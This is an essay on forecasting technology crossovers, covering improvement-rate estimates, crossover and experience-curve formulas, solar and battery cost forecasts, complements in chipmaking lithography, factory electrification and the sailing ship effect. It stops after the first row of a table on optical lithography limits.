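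That leaves a lot of room for error in any one case. In Triulzi and Magee's published figures, the patent estimate of *k* is within a factor of 1.5 of the measured value in 16 of the 30 domains, and off by more than a factor of two in nine. The patent estimates for genome sequencing and batteries are almost the same, although sequencing improved about four times as fast in logarithmic terms. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) added hybrid corn to the original 28 domains. The patent estimate correctly identifies hybrid corn as slow to improve, but is four times the measured rate.

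*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the method to 1,757 domains, which cover nearly the whole US patent system. The estimated rates range from 1.9 to 228.8 percent a year, with a mean of 19 percent, and more than 80 percent of domains fall below 25 percent. The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in these rates. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a range of 2 to 216 percent for the version published in 2021.

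The fastest estimates in that range are the least trustworthy. Magee told MIT News that the domains estimated to improve faster than chips are mostly based on software and algorithms, but Singh said in the same article that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software. These estimates are well above any rate in the 30 domains used to develop the method, and there is almost no data to check them against.

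The distribution is still useful as a starting point. If most technologies improve by less than 25 percent a year, a challenger that appears from a few years of data to be improving by 60 percent a year is probably improving more slowly than that. A forecaster should lower the estimate, and lower it more when its standard error is large.

### Why a high early rate can mislead

Small numbers grow quickly in percentage terms. A prototype that starts at 2 units and gains 5 units every year improves by 250 percent in the first year, 71 percent in the second and less than 20 percent in the sixth. Fitting the first and second halves of the logged series separately will show this decline. If the second slope is much lower, it is the better one to use, and it is worth checking whether the unlogged figures make a straighter line.

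A slope estimated from a short series has large errors, as in the worked example, and the series may cover only a period of unusually fast improvement. Triulzi and Magee's series for fuel cells has only five points, yet its R² is 0.99. Refitting the trend without the first point, and then without the last, is a quick way to see how much the slope depends on each. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept getting more accurate as they used longer histories, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. In AI, models soon reach the top score on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, lengthens the record by placing scores from many overlapping tests on one scale.

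Even a long record of progress does not guarantee that it will continue. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping*, the research group AI Impacts (2023) looked at 11 series and found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. The group identified the periods and plateaus by eye and was looking for cases where progress stopped, so the count does not show how common plateaus are.

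Sometimes a technology improves quickly because spending on it is growing at a rate that cannot last. If performance doubles whenever annual spending quadruples, it improves by 100 percent a year while spending quadruples every year, but by only about 5 percent a year once spending growth slows to 10 percent. The weak link between patent counts and improvement rates does not rule this out, because it comes from comparing different technologies, not from tracking one technology as its budget surges. The remedy is to plot performance against spending as well as time, then calculate the improvement rate for a budget that funders could plausibly sustain.

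A challenger can also improve by using better parts made by others. Dividing out the improvement in those parts gives the challenger's own rate. If its performance rises 40 percent a year while the chips inside it improve by 30 percent, its own contribution is about 8 percent (1.40 / 1.30 ≈ 1.08), and the incumbent may be able to buy the same chips. Switching from obsolete chips to modern ones gives a large gain, but only once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the overall improvement in the cost of running AI models by the fall in hardware prices. It also uses the trend for models that anyone can download and run, because competition among their suppliers makes it less likely that a price cut is just a smaller profit margin.

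Developers naturally publicize the measure on which they are improving fastest, and the choice of measure can greatly change the calculated rate. Farmer and Lafond's data show the cost of hard disk drives falling by 44 percent a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.58. Triulzi and Magee give a rate of 0.32 for growth in the amount of data stored per cubic centimetre, though the periods differ. Both are reasonable measures of the same technology. It is safest to calculate the challenger's rate on the measure that the incumbent's customers already use, and to treat a measure that first appeared in the challenger's publicity as a supplement.

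The hardest bias to correct is in the historical record. People keep long performance series for technologies that turned out to matter, and researchers study the series they can find. Farmer and Lafond chose their 66 series mainly by availability, then dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. That made sense for their purpose, but a forecaster who takes the remaining 53 as typical will expect too much of a new technology. Splitting such a sample in half, as Benson and Magee did, cannot reveal the problem, because the failures are missing from both halves. A better sample starts from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as an old trade directory or a funder's list of grants, and keeps every technology on it, including those whose records stop after three years.

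## Calculating a crossover date and its uncertainty

Once a forecaster has the gap and the two improvement rates, a crossover date takes a single division. Suppose a challenger performs a tenth as well as the incumbent. Its performance grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.40 a year (49 percent), and the incumbent's grows at 0.15 (16 percent). On a logarithmic scale the two trend lines start ln 10, or 2.30, apart and draw closer by 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 each year, so they meet after 2.30 / 0.25 = 9.2 years. In general:

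years to crossover = ln(incumbent's performance / challenger's performance) / (challenger's rate − incumbent's rate)

For costs, the ratio is the challenger's cost divided by the incumbent's, and the rates are rates of decline. If the challenger does not improve faster than the incumbent, it never catches up.

The formula uses only the logarithm of the gap, so a challenger twenty times worse would need less than three extra years. Errors in the rates have larger, asymmetric effects. If the incumbent's rate rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the wait grows from 9.2 years to 15.4, but if it falls to 0.05, the wait shrinks only to 6.6. Crossovers can therefore come later than forecast by more years than they can come early.

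The eight-year series in the previous section ended with the challenger at 70 and the incumbent at 350, and the difference between their slopes was 0.08, plus or minus 0.11. The central estimate of the time to crossover is 20 years from the end of the series. At the favourable end of the range it is eight and a half years, and at the other end the challenger never catches up.

### When cost depends on production

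The formula above assumes that technologies improve as time passes, whatever anyone does. An *experience curve* instead ties cost to cumulative production, the number of units ever made. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time that number doubles. Economists often call this Wright's law, after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. As an equation:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production / starting cumulative production)^(−*w*)

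The exponent *w* sets the fall per doubling, which is 1 − 2^(−*w*). A 20 percent fall corresponds to a *w* of 0.32.

Suppose the challenger costs three times as much as the incumbent, whose cost stays constant, and that each doubling of the challenger's cumulative production cuts its cost by 20 percent. The two costs are equal after ln 3 / −ln 0.8 = 4.9 doublings, or about 30 times today's cumulative production. That takes 13 years if cumulative production grows 30 percent a year and 24 years if it grows 15 percent.

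The incumbent's cost may fall too. If *r* is the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production and *d* is the rate at which the incumbent's cost falls, the wait is ln(cost ratio) / (*wr* − *d*). If the incumbent's cost falls 2 percent a year, the 13-year wait becomes 17 years and the 24-year wait becomes 44.

On an experience curve, the challenger becomes cheap only if production grows, which requires people to buy it while it is still expensive. A forecaster who assumes 30 percent growth is also assuming that these buyers exist, so it helps to calculate how much they would have to pay.

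The extra cost is the area between the challenger's falling cost and the incumbent's price, added up over every unit sold before the crossover. If *Z* is cumulative production so far, *C* the challenger's cost, *P* the incumbent's price and *N* the multiple by which production must grow, then:

extra cost = *Z* × [*C* × (*N*^(1−*w*) − 1) / (1 − *w*) − *P* × (*N* − 1)]

The table applies this to a challenger that costs $300 after a million units, against an incumbent that costs $100.

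| Cumulative units | Challenger's cost | Extra spending since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $300 | – |
| 2 million | $240 | $165 million |
| 4 million | $192 | $225 million |
| 8 million | $154 | $280 million |
| 16 million | $123 | $287 million |
| 30.3 million | $100 | $141 million |

The total is about $1.1 billion. The largest payments come late, when the premium per unit is already small, because sales grow faster than the premium shrinks. A backer who pays for the first two doublings covers only about a third of the total. Faster growth squeezes the payments into fewer years but, ignoring interest, doesn't change the total. If the learning rate is 15 percent per doubling instead of 20, the total rises to $3.0 billion.

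Subsidies don't have to cover all of this, since some buyers, such as operators of early satellites, had good reason to pay more for solar cells. The spending can also be a good investment. If the curve continues after the crossover, the savings repay the $1.1 billion before cumulative production doubles twice more.

### From a date to a probability

A single date gives no idea of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond calculate the likely error from their random walk with drift, in which every surprise is permanent. Two sources of error add up. If the yearly surprises have standard deviation *K*, then after *t* years they have accumulated a variance of *K*²*t*. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and a forecast repeats the same mistake every year for *t* years, which contributes *K*²*t*²/*m*. Together:

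variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The second term exceeds the first when the forecast covers more years than the data do. The variance of a 20-year forecast is 100*K*² if it is based on five yearly changes and 32*K*² if it is based on 33.

To test the formula, they made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. They corrected for this with an extra parameter, which multiplies the variance by about 1.9 over long horizons. They chose its value to match these same errors, so the match in size is weak evidence for the model. The match in how the errors grow is better evidence. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended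 to be slightly slower than predicted.

The same reasoning gives the probability that the challenger will be cheaper in a given year. The steps are:

1. Multiply the difference in rates by *t* and subtract the logarithm of today's cost ratio. This is the challenger's expected advantage.
2. Add the two technologies' values of *K*², multiply by 1.9 × (*t* + *t*²/*m*), and take the square root. This is the standard deviation.
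3. Divide the first result by the second and look up the answer in a table of the normal distribution.

Farmer and Lafond's example compares solar modules in 2013 with an imaginary rival that costs a third as much and has no tendency to get cheaper. Solar's cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year with a *K* of 0.15, estimated from 33 yearly changes. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after ln 3 / 0.10 = 11 years, in 2024. If the rival's cost never fluctuates, solar has roughly a 10 percent chance of being cheaper in 2018, six years before that, and a 72 percent chance in 2030. The chance doesn't reach 90 percent until about 2045, more than twenty years after 2024.

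These are the probabilities that the new technology will be cheaper in a particular year. The probability that it will have been cheaper at least once by then is higher, because costs can cross and then cross back.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues built the equivalent model for experience curves and tested it on 51 products. They used the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have, yet the model's forecasts were only slightly better than the time trend's.

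### Solar power and batteries against the forecasts

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied both models to energy. They also reviewed past projections from the large models that inform climate policy. Nine teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, while the actual decline was 15 percent a year.

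Way and colleagues put much of the blame on limits the modellers imposed, including "floor costs" below which a technology's cost could never fall. One model published in 2014 had a floor of $2,626 per kilowatt for a solar system, when the average system already cost $2,393. A forecaster who adds a floor should be able to name the material or physical limit that sets it.

Their forecasts start from 2020, when solar electricity cost $57 per megawatt-hour. This is a *levelized* cost, the lifetime cost of a plant spread over the electricity it generates. Their time trend, in which the natural logarithm of cost falls by 0.124 a year, gives $31 in 2025, with a 95 percent range of about $16 to $60. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) put the 2025 cost at $44, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. That is roughly $36 in 2020 dollars,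 so the cost fell more slowly than the trend but stayed well inside the range. This was an easy test, though, because the range was wide enough to include the 2020 cost of $57.

Testing the experience curve's forecast requires a figure for cumulative generation. Way and colleagues' exponent of 0.319 means that cost falls 20 percent each time cumulative generation doubles. If cumulative generation grew about 33 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, the curve gives a 2025 cost of $36. If it grew about 47 percent a year, the rate implied by their two historical trends, the curve gives $31, the same as the time trend.

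The cost of solar electricity has recently stopped falling. It rose by 0.6 percent in 2024, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), and was slightly higher again in 2025. Way and colleagues' parameters would produce two years this poor about one time in ten, so the pause is only mild evidence that the trend has ended. The pause also depends on which cost is measured. The cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10 percent in 2024, but changes in financing costs, in where developers built and in how much each plant generated offset the savings.

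Forecasting is difficult even one year ahead. The research firm BloombergNEF expected electricity from fixed-tilt solar plants, whose panels do not follow the sun, to cost $35 in 2025. The actual cost was $39, according to PV Tech's *Solar LCOE saw ‘anomalous’ 6% rise between 2024 and 2025* (2026).

In most places, new solar plants have already passed the crossover on cost per megawatt-hour. In 2024, solar was on average 41 percent cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative, according to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). But solar panels produce nothing at night, so the crossover is different for a buyer who needs constant supply. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) gives $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour for round-the-clock solar with batteries at sunny sites, against over $100 for new gas plants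 and $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China, so the solar and coal ranges overlap. IRENA expects the cost of firm solar to fall about 30 percent by 2030, a logarithmic rate of 0.07 a year. If coal stays at $70, the most expensive of these solar sites would match it after ln(82/70) / 0.07, or a little over two years.

Battery forecasts are harder to check because several different prices have similar names. Way and colleagues start from $310 per kilowatt-hour for an installed storage system, whereas the best-known survey, by BloombergNEF, covers battery packs alone. Comparing the two would make the forecast look far too pessimistic. A safer check applies the forecast rate of decline, 0.146 a year, to the pack price, which was $139 in 2023 according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). At that rate, the price would fall to $104 in 2025 and $90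 in 2026. The survey found $108 for 2025, and BloombergNEF expected $105 for 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

The average also combines markets whose prices move very differently. The price of packs for stationary storage fell 45 percent in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour (ESS News, *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh*), so a forecast for all batteries would have badly misled someone planning a storage plant. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the overall decline partly to surplus factories and fierce competition. Both lower prices without necessarily lowering production costs, and some of the decline could reverse if the surplus disappears.

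Anyone reusing the battery forecast has to choose between two exponents for lithium-ion cells, because Way and colleagues give 0.342 in their text and 0.421 in a table. With the first, cost falls 21 percent per doubling, and with the second, 25 percent. After five doublings, the cost is about a third higher with the first exponent than with the second.

### Whether to use time or production

Forecasts based on time and on cumulative production are usually the same because production usually grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production grows at rate *r* and cost falls with exponent *w*, then cost falls at a constant rate of *w* × *r* a year. In Lafond and colleagues' data on solar modules, *w* is 0.380 and *r* is 0.318. Their product is 0.1209, and the rate of cost decline measured directly over time is 0.1213.

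The two explanations can be told apart only when production grows unevenly, and cumulative production smooths out much of the unevenness. A bad year for sales barely changes a total built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows about 10 percent a year, its cumulative total fluctuates less than a quarter as much as production itself.

An experience curve can also fit well when production has little to do with the progress. In the same data, milk appears to get 83 percent cheaper with every doubling of cumulative output, which is implausibly fast for learning by dairies. The rate is so high because the cost measure fell 2 percent a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1 percent, and the fitted curve assigns the whole decline to output.

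Cheaper products also sell better, so causation runs both ways. Way and colleagues present an argument by the economist William Nordhaus about how far this can mislead analysts. Suppose that doubling production cuts cost by 7 percent, and that cost also falls 5 percent a year for unrelated reasons. Suppose too that demand grows 10 percent a year on its own, and that each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by 1 percent. An analyst who fits an experience curve to this data will find that cost falls 24 percent per doubling. A government that paid for an extra doubling because of that figure would get less than a third of the saving it expected.

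The best evidence on whether production lowers costs comes from a case where price did not drive production. During the Second World War, the United States ordered tanks and aircraft because it needed them, then cut production sharply as the war ended. Way and colleagues cite a study of this period by Lafond and others, which attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production and half to a general trend over time. The study covers only one country's military industry in an emergency, but it makes it look unlikely that either production or the trend over time explains the whole fall in a technology's costs.

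For a forecast a few years ahead, with production growing steadily, time is a better choice than production because production would itself have to be forecast. Time also suits technologies still in the laboratory, which can improve a lot before anyone manufactures them in quantity. Production becomes more useful when its growth is about to change. Once solar dominates the energy supply, for example, its production may grow only as fast as energy demand, perhaps 2 percent a year. The experience curve would then predict that costs fall by less than 1 percent a year, while the time trend would still predict a fall of 12 percent a year.

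Forecasting from production is also the only useful choice for someone deciding whether to buy more of the challenger, since a time trend gives the same date however much they buy. But they should allow for production causing only part of the decline in cost. In the earlier example, raising production growth from 15 to 30 percent a year brought the crossover forward from 24 years to 13. If production causes only half of the decline, the same increase in growth brings it forward to 17 years.

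## Checking what else must be ready before the new technology can win

If you calculate a crossover date from test results, you assume that buyers will get the performance the engineers measured. In 1988, toolmakers began selling chipmaking machines that used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Chipmakers wanted finer circuits, and the new machines could print finer ones than the market-leading machines could. But the new machines took 11 years to gain the lead, largely because the light-sensitive coating they needed was not ready.

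The coating is a complement, as charging stations are for electric cars. Adner and Kapoor distinguish complements from *components* by who combines them with the rest of the product, regardless of which company manufactures them. The battery is a component because the carmaker installs it, but the driver has to find a charger, so a shortage of chargers lowers only the car's performance as-used.

### Two obstacles and four regimes

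Adner and Kapoor's framework combines two obstacles to substitution. The *emergence challenge* is how hard it is to supply the complements the new technology lacks. The *extension opportunity* is how much the old technology can still improve through its design, components or complements. Rating each as low or high gives four regimes.

A new technology should replace an old one fastest when its complements already exist and the old one has little room to improve, as when ink-jet printers replaced dot-matrix ones. If the complements exist but the old technology can still improve a lot, the two should coexist for years. Hybrid cars, for example, could use existing petrol stations, but ordinary petrol engines kept getting more efficient.

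If the complements are missing and the old technology has little room to improve, it should keep its customers until the complements arrive and then lose them quickly. High-definition television sets, for example, were of little use until broadcasters changed their equipment. The new technology should take over most slowly when the complements are missing and the old technology is still improving. Adner and Kapoor placed fully electric cars in this category in 2011.

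### Ten transitions in chipmaking

They tested the framework on lithography, the process that prints circuits on chips. A lithography tool shines light through a *mask*, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer coated with *resist*, a film that changes chemically where the light hits it. The toolmaker supplies the light source and the lens. The chipmaker adds the mask and the resist, so these are the complements. They also appear in the standard formula for resolution:

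smallest printable feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture depends mainly on the lens, and *k*₁ mainly on the mask and resist. A shorter wavelength therefore gives finer circuits only if the chipmaker has a mask and resist that work at that wavelength.

Ten new generations of tool reached the market between 1972 and 2009. Adner and Kapoor interviewed 32 industry experts, for two hours on average, about the obstacles each generation faced. To measure the emergence challenge, they counted articles about mask and resist problems in the trade journal *Solid State Technology*, excluding those published more than five years after the tool's launch. They rated the challenge as high if the count was above the average of 4.6. To measure the extension opportunity, they compared the old generation's best tool at the time the new generation arrived with the best tool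 the old generation produced afterwards.

They measured the pace of substitution as the number of years from a generation's first sale to the year its market share passed the previous leader's. They appear to count both the first and last years, since they give 7 years for I-line tools, which went on sale in 1985 and took the lead in 1991.

| Missing complements | Old technology's room to improve | Prediction | Transitions, with years to market lead |
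|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to supply | Little | Fastest | Contact to proximity (2), proximity to projection (2), projection to G-line (5), 193 nm to 193 nm immersion (4) |
| Easy to supply | Much | Intermediate | G-line to I-line (7) |
| Hard to supply | Little | Slow, then sudden | Projection to E-beam (never), projection to X-ray (never) |
| Hard to supply | Much | Slowest | I-line to 248 nm (11), 248 nm to 193 nm (11), 193 nm to 157 nm (never) |

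The average was about 3 years where both obstacles were low and more than 11 where both were high.

How hard complements were to supply explains most of this pattern. All five generations with easy complements took the lead within 7 years, while the five with hard ones took 11 years or never did. If the "hard" labels were unrelated to speed, the chance that they would fall on the five slowest transitions would be 1 in 252.

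There is less evidence that the old technology's room to improve affects the timing. Among the generations with easy complements, only one case supports it, since I-line took 7 years and the others took 2 to 5. The explanation is plausible because G-line lenses kept improving for six years after I-line's launch.

None of the ten transitions shows the predicted slow start followed by a sudden switch. E-beam tools, which draw the circuit with a beam of electrons, went on sale in 1976, and X-ray tools in 1978. Both needed new resists, and X-ray also needed new masks. Before anyone had solved these problems, toolmakers launched G-line, which needed less from its complements and overtook projection tools in 5 years. Adner and Kapoor reasonably infer that projection had been vulnerable all along, but G-line was not one of the technologies they had expected to overtake it. A new technology held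 up by its complements can lose to a later one that is easier to adopt.

Complements were not E-beam's only problem either. It could take 10 hours to pattern one wafer, nearly ten times as long as optical tools took. X-ray is a cleaner example, and its backers were patient. In Semiconductor Digest, the team at IBM's X-ray centre still called X-ray the best option for future manufacturing after running the centre for five years. Rebecca Henderson's earlier study put more weight on improvements in optical tools than on X-ray's own difficulties.

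The prices buyers paid suggest that they needed the extra resolution, unlike many disk-drive buyers, who did not need extra capacity. Resolution alone accounted for 88 percent of the variation in tool prices, and a tool that could print features half the size cost about 2.2 times as much. This counts against the alternative explanation that buyers had no use for better resolution.

### What the lithography study can support

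The ratings rely partly on hindsight. When a tool launched, an analyst could not have counted articles from the next five years or known the average for all ten generations. The experts also knew which tools had succeeded.

Another problem with the measure of extension is that slow substitution can cause the old technology to improve. In its 1991 roadmap, the industry expected 248-nanometre tools to reach their limit in 1996, with features of 250 nanometres. When resist problems delayed the 193-nanometre tools, companies moved research money into improving the 248-nanometre ones, which reached 130 nanometres in 2001. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that they measured the improvement companies achieved, which depends on where companies direct their research money. The long wait for 193-nanometre tools therefore partly caused the "extension opportunity" that is supposed to explain it.

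All ten cases also come from one industry with unusually well-informed customers. More importantly, every new generation already had better resolution than the market leader when it went on sale. The study therefore shows what can delay substitution after a new technology overtakes the old one in measured performance, but not how long a technology that starts out worse takes to catch up.

### The resist that held up 248-nanometre tools

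Work on the missing resist began long before the tools went on sale. According to Distillations' *Patterning the World*, IBM was expecting new tools in 1979 whose lamps gave only a thirtieth as much light at 248 nanometres as at longer wavelengths. IBM needed either a lamp 30 times brighter or a resist 30 times more sensitive.

The chemists Grant Willson, Jean Fréchet and Hiroshi Ito chose to work on the resist, and looked for one in which a little light would start a chain reaction. In the resist they designed, light releases a small amount of acid, which drives the chain reaction when the wafer is heated. The version they patented in 1982 was 100 to 200 times as sensitive as conventional resists.

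The resist then failed in the factory. Its sensitivity varied widely, and a skin that would not dissolve sometimes formed on the surface. A colleague who had worked on disk drives suggested that something in the air was to blame, and filtering the air solved the problem. By 1986 IBM was using the resist to mass-produce memory chips on lamp-based tools, two years before the date Adner and Kapoor give for the first commercial 248-nanometre generation. But IBM kept the resist to itself and treated the air filtering as a trade secret into the early 1990s.

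Other chipmakers needed a resist they could buy and that would work in their own factories. Commercial suppliers were selling versions by the early 1990s, but contamination remained a serious obstacle. Ito (2008), in *Rise of chemical amplification resists from laboratory curiosity to paradigm*, recalls a "devastating" problem with delays between exposure and baking, which researchers traced to alkaline substances in the air. In 1994 Ito, Seeger and colleagues described a resist that tolerated delays of up to four hours.

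Adner and Kapoor's count of conference papers fits this history. Papers on 248-nanometre resists first appeared in 1984, peaked in 1994 and then fell sharply, just as sales of the tools took off.

Meanwhile, the older I-line tools were improving. At the same *k*₁ and numerical aperture, moving from I-line's 365-nanometre wavelength to 248 would shrink the smallest feature by 32 percent. A new kind of mask shrank I-line's smallest feature by 30 percent, from 500 nanometres to 350, so chipmakers could get nearly the same gain without changing wavelength. The 248-nanometre tools overtook projection tools after 5 years and G-line after 8, but I-line only after 11. The resist problem was the same in all three cases, which suggests that the strength of the older technology mattered. But I-line was also taking customers from the other two types, which makes the comparison less reliable.

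A suitable resist existed in 1986, but an analyst at the time would have learned more by asking when an ordinary chipmaker could buy one.

### Factories that had to be rebuilt around the motor

Sometimes the missing complement is a different way of organizing work, which nobody can supply ready-made. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this affected American factories as they changed from steam to electric power.

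In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. Early adopters generally replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and a few gave every machine its own motor.

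Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Once every machine had its own motor, manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed between them, and use overhead cranes where shafts and belts had been in the way. Devine quotes the engineer F. B. Crocker, who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901 and said that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were early adopters, who probably had the most to gain, but even a much smaller increase would have exceeded the saving on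 fuel. A forecaster who compared the motor only with the steam engine would have missed most of the motor's value.

The economist Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when he used it to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

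The productivity gains came later still. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour worked rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, then 72 percent in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by about half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) connects the acceleration to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which saved capital as well as labour. The timing fits, but much else changed after the First World War, so the timing cannot show how much of the increase was due to electrification.

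Some owners never reorganized. One shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts in 1962.

### Listing complements and dating the slowest

1. **Choose one type of buyer and follow the product from delivery to useful result.** List everything else the buyer must own, buy, learn or rearrange. For a 248-nanometre tool, the list includes masks, resist and clean air. For a factory motor, it includes a new floor plan, and for the neural networks of the 2000s, graphics processors and large sets of labelled images.

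2. **Cross off what the buyer already has.** Immersion tools, which put liquid between the lens and the wafer, could use existing masks and resists with minor improvements, and took the lead in 4 years.

3. **Record how far each remaining item has come.** It may work in a laboratory, work inside one company, be on general sale, or be reliable in ordinary use. The 248-nanometre resist reached these stages in about 1980, 1986, the early 1990s and 1994. The date that matters is usually the last one.

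4. **Find the slowest item.** Adner and Kapoor point out that it hardly matters whether a fuel cell for cars is ready in four years or eight if the hydrogen supply network will take decades. When several dates are uncertain, the chance that everything will be ready is lower than the chance for any one item. If three complements each have an independent 70 percent chance of being ready by 2035, the chance that all three will be is only 34 percent.

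5. **Compare that date with the crossover date from the performance trends.** If both kinds of work are going on at once, use the later date. If suppliers won't start on a complement until the challenger is selling well, add the delays together.

6. **Recalculate the challenger's lead at that date.** A 40 percent lead disappears in seven years if the incumbent improves by 5 percent a year and the challenger stands still.

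7. **Check the industry's own schedule against its record.** Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that lithography roadmaps promised mainstream use in three to five years, but that new tools usually took twice as long, and many never took off. Later, a fall in the number of technical papers about the slowest complement may mean that researchers have solved the problem. It can also mean that they have given up, so check whether sales of the complement are rising.

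## How incumbents respond: late improvement and hybrids

Most crossover forecasts assume that the incumbent will keep improving at its past rate, and they often put the crossover too early. This is partly because a speedup in the incumbent's improvement delays the crossover by more than an equal slowdown brings it forward. In the earlier example of a challenger that performs a tenth as well as the incumbent, the wait was 9.2 years, but it averages 11 if the incumbent's rate of improvement is equally likely to be 0.10 higher or 0.10 lower.

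Incumbents can also improve faster than their past rate suggests. Their makers can borrow parts developed for the challenger, and their users can find ways around a limit that everyone had thought was physical. A single improvement delays the crossover by the logarithm of the gain divided by the difference between the two technologies' rates of improvement. In the same example, a one-off gain of 20 percent adds nine months, and a sixfold gain adds seven years.

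### The sailing ship effect

Some writers on innovation claim that old technologies improve *because* a new one threatens them. They call this the *sailing ship effect*, after the advances in sailing ships during the nineteenth century, when steamships were taking their trade. If the claim is right, the incumbent's past rate of improvement is too low to use in a forecast. If its makers would have improved it anyway, forecasters can use the past rate, provided they measure it over a long enough period.

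*From Sail to Steam* (2025) uses nearly 70,000 arrivals at Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 to estimate that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 percent, so a ten-day passage took three or four days. But merchant ships competed mainly on carrying cargo cheaply and reliably, as Damásio and Mendonça point out in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (2022). An improved sailing ship could still make money that way.

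Historians object that sailing ships improved too early for competition from steam to have been the cause. In *Speed under sail during the early industrial revolution (c. 1750–1830)*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2019) used daily log entries to find that British naval and East India Company ships became considerably faster after the 1770s. In *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar report that losses and insurance rates on ocean routes almost halved between the 1780s and the 1820s, and credit better navigation and changes in shipbuilding such as copper sheathing. Steamships were not yet competing for ocean cargo. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, concludes that sailing merchant ships had modernized before steam became an effective competitor. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two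 supposed examples of the sailing ship effect and found it in neither.

Later statistical work has reopened the question. Damásio and Mendonça studied the average tonnage of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. A standard linear test found no influence in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and found that steam's growth in one year helped to predict sail's growth in the next. The estimated reverse effect was larger but had a wider margin of error and was not statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that steam led and sail followed. Average tonnage also rises when the owners of small sailing ships switch to steam, even if nobody builds a better sailing ship. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) report in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* that their own statistics confirm the effect.

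Sailing ships' gains before the 1820s cannot have been a response to steam at sea, and researchers still disagree about whether the later gains were. A forecaster can avoid taking sides by fitting the incumbent's trend separately for the years before and after the challenger appeared. If the two slopes are similar, the forecaster can use the past rate without adjusting it for the incumbent's response to the threat.

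### How the limits of optical lithography moved

An incumbent can also last longer than forecast because the forecaster was wrong about its limits. Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994; final version 1995) traced the predicted limits of optical lithography. Experts had been confidently predicting since 1977 that X-rays or electron beams would replace it.

Their reasoning used the resolution formula from the previous section, in which the smallest feature equals *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture. They took 240 nanometres as the shortest practical wavelength and 1.0 as the value of *k*₁. The numerical aperture seemed to be stuck at about 0.167, for two reasons. The reflective lenses then in use could not easily exceed it, and a larger aperture reduces the *depth of focus*, the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp:

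depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the size of the smallest feature. Combining the two formulas with *k*₁ at 1.0 gives a maximum aperture of 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. This apparent optical limit therefore depended partly on how much error the customers could tolerate.

Chipmakers then learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size, which tripled the permissible aperture. Nikon and Canon, which entered the industry in the early 1980s, helped develop refractive lenses that made larger apertures possible. Better resists and process control reduced *k*₁. The table shows how these changes move the calculated limit if the wavelength stays at 240 nanometres.

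| Assumptions | Numerical aperture | *k*₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' view around 1978–80 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 nm |
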